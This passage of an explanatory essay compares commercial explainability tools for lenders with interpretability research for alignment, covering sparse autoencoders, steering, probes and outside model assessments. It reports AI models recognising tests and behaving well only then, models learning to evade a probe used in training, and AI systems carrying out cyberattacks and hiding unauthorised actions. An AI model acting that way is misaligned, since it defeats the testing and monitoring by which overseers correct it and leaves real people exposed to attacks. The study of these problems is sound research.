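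A group of industry members advising the two regulators has gone further by redefining explainability for generative AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe the group's approach as "outcomes-based", with explainability meaning an understanding of how decisions are made and whether the system behaves as intended. The group's example relies on human review, auditable documents and attempts to make the system fail. Members also wanted firms to test the complete system as well as its parts, because suppliers can update one model without changing the others.

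This broader definition suits firms that have no access to the model inside a supplier's product. It also suits firms more generally, because it is easier to show that a system passed its tests than to say why it refused someone. An outcomes test might show that 99% of refusals were sound, but a refused applicant wants to know about their own case, and Article 22C still gives them a right to information about it.

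The members also reported that banks often class generative AI as high risk under SS1/23, which they thought could lead to excessive controls. They suggested taking safeguards into account when classifying a system. If regulators accepted that, a product that records and restricts what agents do could lower a bank's costs, much as a good explanation can for a credit model. TrueFoundry, Seldon's buyer, already sells such a product.

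Regulators still ask for clear communication. In November 2026 the FCA used *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) to set out what it expects of firms that build or use agents. These firms must communicate transparently with consumers, O'Hanlon reports in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026).

Some banks still want to look inside the models. In October 2026 two quantitative analysts at Barclays, Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat, discussed their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability on a podcast (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, 2026). A bank can't use such methods on a language model it can reach only through a supplier's website or programming interface.

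## How do these products differ from interpretability for alignment, and does one help the other?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Some use interpretability to look inside general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents, for hidden aims, deception or knowledge that doesn't appear in the models' output. Seldon and Leap work with much narrower models, which typically predict one column of a table.

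| | Explaining a lender's model (Seldon) | Finding patterns in data (Leap) | Interpretability for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model studied | A model with one task, such as predicting missed payments | A model that Leap trains on the customer's table | A general model that writes text, uses software and acts on instructions |
| Question | Why did the model refuse this applicant? | What has the model learned about borrowers? | Does the model have aims or knowledge it doesn't state? |
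| User | The lender's staff, auditors and applicants | A scientist or analyst | Researchers at an AI lab, or outside assessors |
| Test of success | The reasons match what the model did, and people can use them | The pattern recurs in new data | The finding correctly predicts the model's behaviour, or lets researchers change it |
| Cost of a wrong answer | An unfair refusal or a breach of the law | A wasted experiment | The lab releases a model that works against its developers or users |

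A lender can usually discover its mistakes by comparing refusal rates and waiting to see who repays. An AI lab may not have time to correct a mistake if a model with access to computers and money acts against its developers' intentions, and ordinary testing may not reveal the problem beforehand. The classifier that Slack and colleagues disguised applied a harmless rule whenever it recognised a row of data as artificial. A language model can similarly learn to behave well when it recognises a test, even if nobody designed it to.

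### Splitting activations into features

A language model produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. A single activation often seems to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept its own direction, which is a particular combination of activations. Researchers call these directions features. The word has a different meaning in a credit model, where features are input columns such as income.

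A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to find these directions. It expands perhaps 4,000 activations into 50,000 feature strengths, nearly all of which must be zero for any one token, whereas the autoencoder in Seldon's counterfactual methods compresses a row into a few numbers. Researchers train and use a sparse autoencoder as follows.

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and save the activations *a* from one layer.
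2. The encoder calculates a strength *f*ᵢ for each feature, using learned weights, and sets any negative strength to zero.
3. The decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the strengths:

   *â* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

   where *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, with a length of 1, and *b* is a fixed starting point.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

The loss is |*a* − *â*|² + *λ* × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …). Researchers, or another language model, then read the texts on which each feature is strongest and name the feature.

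The first term of the loss measures how poorly the decoder reconstructs the activations. The second is the L1 penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and *λ* sets its strength.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, a customer's message to a bank produces (3, 4), and *b* is zero. The autoencoder has three directions: "refund" at (1, 0), "anger" at (0, 1) and "complaint" at (0.6, 0.8). Three units of "refund" and four of "anger" rebuild the activations exactly, and so do five units of "complaint". With *λ* at 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for "refund" and "anger" together and 0.5 for "complaint" alone, so training favours the single feature.

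The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. For "complaint", a strength of 4.95 rebuilds the activations slightly worse than the true strength of 5 but has a lower loss, 0.4975. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduce this bias in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by separating the decision about which features are present from the estimate of their strength.

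It is much harder to tell whether an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses, because nobody has a complete list of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating artificial data from known features, much as the Virginia Tech and Amazon researchers planted mechanisms in simulated tables. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. That figure may not apply to real language models, which may differ from the artificial data. But the test shows that an autoencoder can rebuild activations without finding what produced them, just as "refund" and "anger" rebuild (3, 4) perfectly even if the model's real concept is "complaint".

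### Steering a model

Researchers can also use a direction to change what a model does. This is called steering, and it consists of adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running:

*a*′ = *a* + *s* × *d*

A positive *s* strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. The later layers then use the altered activations, so the model may write a different answer. In the example, weakening "complaint" might lead the model to treat the message as a routine question.

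Steering can have side effects because directions overlap. Subtracting 2.5 units of "complaint" from (3, 4) leaves (1.5, 2), which also halves the activation in the "refund" direction. The model might then lose the information that the customer wanted money back. Steering other features has little effect. In Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering it will change the model's behaviour.

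Researchers can find a steering direction without a sparse autoencoder by writing two prompts that differ in one respect, running both, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Anthropic used such a direction in 2025 when it audited its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model before release. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic subtracted a direction that represented awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%.

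This is good evidence that looking inside a model can reveal something its answers don't show. It doesn't show that the model would misbehave in 8% of similar situations outside a test. The researchers removed only some of the model's awareness of the test, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because steering might cause some of the bad behaviour by disturbing other concepts, a difficulty Google DeepMind acknowledges. Researchers could test for this by subtracting random directions of the same size and seeing whether misbehaviour rises as much.

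### Google DeepMind's reassessment

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then tested whether they were useful for a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on trying to detect prompts that asked for help with something harmful. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, wording meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The team trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training set.

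The simplest detector was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

Score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *c*

A high score means the prompt is probably harmful. The probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used one feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit even the training prompts. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

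The team also tried linear probes on the activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt, and these did worse too, apparently because the autoencoder was discarding information about harmful intent. The autoencoder's main success was helping the team find a fault in the data. The harmful and harmless prompts had small formatting differences, such as a bracket at the end, that a detector could have used as a shortcut. The team removed these differences before comparing the detectors, so the linear probe benefited too.

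Smith and colleagues decided to give such research lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. Their reasons included their own result and other researchers' findings that sparse autoencoders did poorly at steering and at making a model forget information.

By December 2025 the team had also dropped full reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it says it was disappointed by its own and others' progress. It now prefers tasks with a measurable result, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, and recommends trying the simplest methods first. These include asking the model questions and reading its written reasoning, neither of which requires access to the model's internals.

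Google DeepMind's team still thinks sparse autoencoders are good for finding things nobody expected. It considers them a poor choice when researchers already know what they are looking for, because labelled examples usually work better. Leap makes a similar case for its Discovery Engine but, unlike Google DeepMind with sparse autoencoders, hasn't tested the engine's patterns against those of simpler methods.

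### Disagreement over how readable networks are

Anthropic continued to develop sparse autoencoders. In its June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, researchers in its fellowship programme call them "a valuable tool" and describe a version that averages over a whole turn in a conversation.

Anthropic also has a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. It uses gradients to measure how activations at one layer affect the model's output, then averages those gradients over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups the activations, averages each group separately and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it was better than the original at finding the intermediate facts a model used in its reasoning.

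In an October 2026 post, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the US company Goodfire, argues that networks may be easier to read than most of the field believes. The post re-examines Inception v1, the image classifier that Leap had used to test its prototypes. One of its neurons (the units that produce activations) responds to both cars and cats, which researchers had taken as a sign that it mixed unrelated concepts. Cammarata now says the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

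A single neuron in an old image classifier is weak evidence about today's language models, but if the same were true of most neurons, sparse autoencoders would be solving a problem that barely exists. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

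Goodfire has also published evidence from language models. In one model, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the prediction error by only 2.9%, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). Most neurons also appeared to have a single role. Testingthewaters finds the work well thought through but points out that the leading labs keep their model designs secret, so nobody outside those labs can tell whether it applies to their models.

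### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

In 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal how a model works, and warned that AI was advancing faster than interpretability. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus from this long-term goal to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

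Lindsey mainly worries that reading a model's answers and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants monitors that read activations directly.

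Incidents are the other source of pressure. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic's researchers now help investigate why. They may need to establish whether a model knew its target was real or believed it was in an exercise, and the written record doesn't always settle this.

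Several participants in the Bank of England's February roundtable wanted to shift from understanding models to testing them. That may be reasonable for a credit model, which cannot detect a test unless someone builds in a way to do so. It is riskier for a language model that detects tests and does not write out all of its reasoning.

### Conjecture and Apollo Research

Two other London organisations began with alignment rather than a business product. Conjecture, founded in 2022, published early research on sparse autoencoders by Lee Sharkey and two colleagues in December of that year. It then turned to building AI systems that reason in ways people can follow, an approach it called cognitive emulation, and to products such as Verbalize, a transcription tool. Transcription customers had no particular need for interpretability research, so Verbalize could bring in money without testing whether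 anyone would pay for that research.

Sharkey went on to Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems and originally combined interpretability with evaluations, which test how models behave. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which Sharkey led, is a joint paper by researchers from many organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap was also an author, so Leap's involvement in alignment research didn't end completely when it moved into scientific data.

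Apollo has since become better known for evaluations. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of four outside organisations that would assess OpenAI's models from within the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during OpenAI's own use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

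For this, OpenAI is giving Apollo access to training data, records of suspicious behaviour and models at different stages of training. OpenAI's description of Apollo's task doesn't mention analysing activations. Evaluations are probably easier to sell than interpretability because a lab can immediately understand a result such as whether a model tried to switch off its monitoring. In interpretability, the meaning of a feature can remain in dispute for years.

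Sharkey and some of Apollo's other interpretability researchers later moved to Goodfire, which had far more money for this kind of work.

### Goodfire's business

Goodfire, based in San Francisco, sells research and software for working with the internals of large models. It was founded in June 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*, and has raised more than $200 million. That is about six times Seldon's total funding and roughly 70 times the uncertain figure of $3 million for Leap.

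Most of the money came in two rounds. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors and says the company will develop its platform, Ember, "in partnership with customers". Goodfire's 2026 announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, reports another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

Like Leap, Goodfire looks for scientific discoveries. Work-Bench, one of its investors, lists the Arc Institute and the Mayo Clinic as Goodfire's partners. It also says Goodfire found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by reverse-engineering a model trained on biological data, though an investor's account isn't enough to establish that the markers are real. Unlike Leap, which trains a new model on each customer's table, Goodfire studies large models that may have been trained on far more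 data than any one laboratory holds.

Goodfire's work with Ai2, the US institute behind AutoDiscovery, is closer to alignment. Ai2 described it in September 2026. Developers often give a language model pairs of answers and train it to prefer the better one. The model can also learn unintended behaviour, such as flattery if the better answers tend to flatter the user. Goodfire predicted how such training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested fixes that kept the wider improvements from training.

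Goodfire could do this because Ai2 publishes its models together with the data and code used to train them.

### When a detector becomes part of training

Goodfire also uses interpretability to shape models during training, an approach it calls intentional design. Work-Bench credits this approach with halving the rate at which a language model states falsehoods. Longterm Wiki reports that safety researchers disagree significantly over whether it weakens interpretability as an independent check.

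Suppose a linear probe gives a false statement a score of 5, and training penalises any score above 3. The model could learn to avoid the penalty either by no longer making the statement or by making it with slightly different activations that score 2. The second change leaves the model just as untruthful and makes the probe useless for auditing it.

Developers can reduce this risk by keeping a second probe out of training and using it only to check the result, much as an analyst sets aside hold-out data. This safeguard is incomplete, because training against one probe may also weaken the other if both rely on similar directions.

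Guide Labs, another US start-up, which has raised $9.3 million in a first funding round, avoids some of these difficulties by designing models to be interpretable from the start. Cynthia Rudin recommends a similar approach to lenders. Google DeepMind sees some progress in designing such models, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most advanced ones.

### Have customers' tools reached the leading models?

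Goodfire comes closest. OpenAI's November announcement names it as one of the four assessors. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training. A company that develops its software with paying customers will therefore use it at one of the leading labs.

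This was a plan in November, and it will take time to learn whether the platform finds problems that OpenAI's own researchers would have missed. The platform does seem able to handle very large models. In February 2026, Goodfire published a post about collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

OpenAI's interest in Goodfire seems to have grown out of security incidents. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than four times its February valuation, but Goodfire reportedly refused.

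Goodfire's independence as an assessor is less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is also a Goodfire shareholder.

The terms also restrict the assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers employee-level access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo, for instance, can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

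There is no sign that a leading lab has used Alibi, leap-ie or the Discovery Engine to study its main models. None of the three suits a model that writes free-form text.

Leap did build one tool for language models. PIZZA, which the company introduced under the title "Why did ChatGPT say that?", scores how much each part of a prompt contributed to the answer. It changes part of the prompt, runs the model again and measures how the answer changes. This is a black-box method, so it also works on hosted models.

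The simplest version changes one token at a time, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about 1,000 extra answers. Rumbelow explains that working word by word reduces this by roughly a quarter. A more efficient version starts with large chunks and divides only those that matter. For example, if it splits the prompt into ten chunks of 100 tokens and only one matters, it divides that chunk into ten chunks of ten. If only one of those matters, it tests that chunk's ten tokens, for a total of 30 extra answers. But if every token matters, this version could need 4,000 or more.

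PIZZA could help show whether a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a chatbot, influenced an answer, but not whether the model had recognised a test or had an aim it didn't mention. A lab has little reason to pay for PIZZA, since its own engineers could write similar software and, unlike Leap's customers, can read the model's activations.

Most of the help has gone from alignment research to business. Rumbelow worked in AI safety before founding Leap, and the two Barclays analysts who discussed monitoring AI in October 2026 used methods from mechanistic interpretability.

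### The 2023 argument about Leap

Leap Labs announced itself on an online forum in 2023. It argued that interpretability had to grow "in the real world" and that a company could create jobs for alignment researchers. Readers asked Rumbelow whether such a company would make AI safer. One commenter agreed that people had to use interpretability outside the laboratory, and thought it would help with far more capable AI only if they had used and stress-tested it in working products long before such AI arrived.

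The history of Shapley values partly supports this. Because so many data scientists used them, researchers could observe how people misread the charts and how correlated columns distorted the rankings. But an AI lab can't use these lessons to determine whether a direction in a language model represents awareness of being tested. Anthropic got evidence on that by trying its method on Sonnet 4.5, a model it was about to release. The commenter's advice holds best when the product being tested resembles the systems people worry about.

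Leap also predicted that governments would regulate and audit powerful models, and wanted those audits to use its methods. Another commenter strongly agreed that safety researchers were neglecting regulation. Governments did pass laws, but the British and European rules on automated decisions created only indirect demand for explanation methods. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents Goodfire's assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Leap was right that outside audits were coming, but the interpretability work went to Goodfire, a much larger company.

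The commenter who welcomed Leap's interest in regulation objected to its plan to speed up scientific AI. They argued that basic insights into how models work can make AI more capable as well as safer, so presenting this work as safety research might be "safety washing". They admitted that the same criticism applied to much alignment research, including some of their own.

Rumbelow replied that Leap would use its methods on narrow models, and asked whether the commenter was worried about those. The commenter wasn't, but thought that methods developed on narrow models might be risky elsewhere. Leap's products so far support Rumbelow's position. A model that predicts crop yields from 5,000 rows can't do anything else, and Leap's extraction method hasn't spread because Leap keeps it secret. Goodfire's work supports the commenter's worry more, because the company applies interpretability to both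 biological models and language models and also uses it to train them. Some narrow models could also be dangerous if misused, such as one that predicted which mutations help a virus spread.

Another reader asked how Leap would avoid making AI more capable. Rumbelow expected any gains to be small and mostly specific to one model, such as finding that it needed more varied training data. That describes Goodfire's work with Ai2 fairly well. But capability and safety are hard to separate, as the reader had suspected. Halving a language model's false statements would be a larger gain in capability, and it would also make the model safer to rely on.

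Leap is hard to accuse of safety washing, because it said from the start that it was a for-profit company with an interest in science. It also published its research on prototypes and entered a competition to find hidden faults. Still, Open Philanthropy gave Leap a grant under its programme on risks from advanced AI, and the "side quest" became Leap's main business. Leap had hoped to build an interpretability system for every leading lab, but funders concerned about those risks got much less than that.

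The same commenter doubted that interpretability had produced much useful knowledge about the world and asked for examples. Rumbelow gave three, including work by DeepMind with pure mathematicians. The researchers had trained a model to predict one property of knots from others, then used gradients to see which inputs mattered most. This pointed the mathematicians to a relationship they hadn't noticed, and they then proved a theorem about it.

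That example is still more convincing than the later ones from Leap and Goodfire, because a proof settles whether a mathematical pattern is real. The link between manganese and root layout still needs to be tested on new plants, and Goodfire's markers for Alzheimer's disease need to be tested in new patients.
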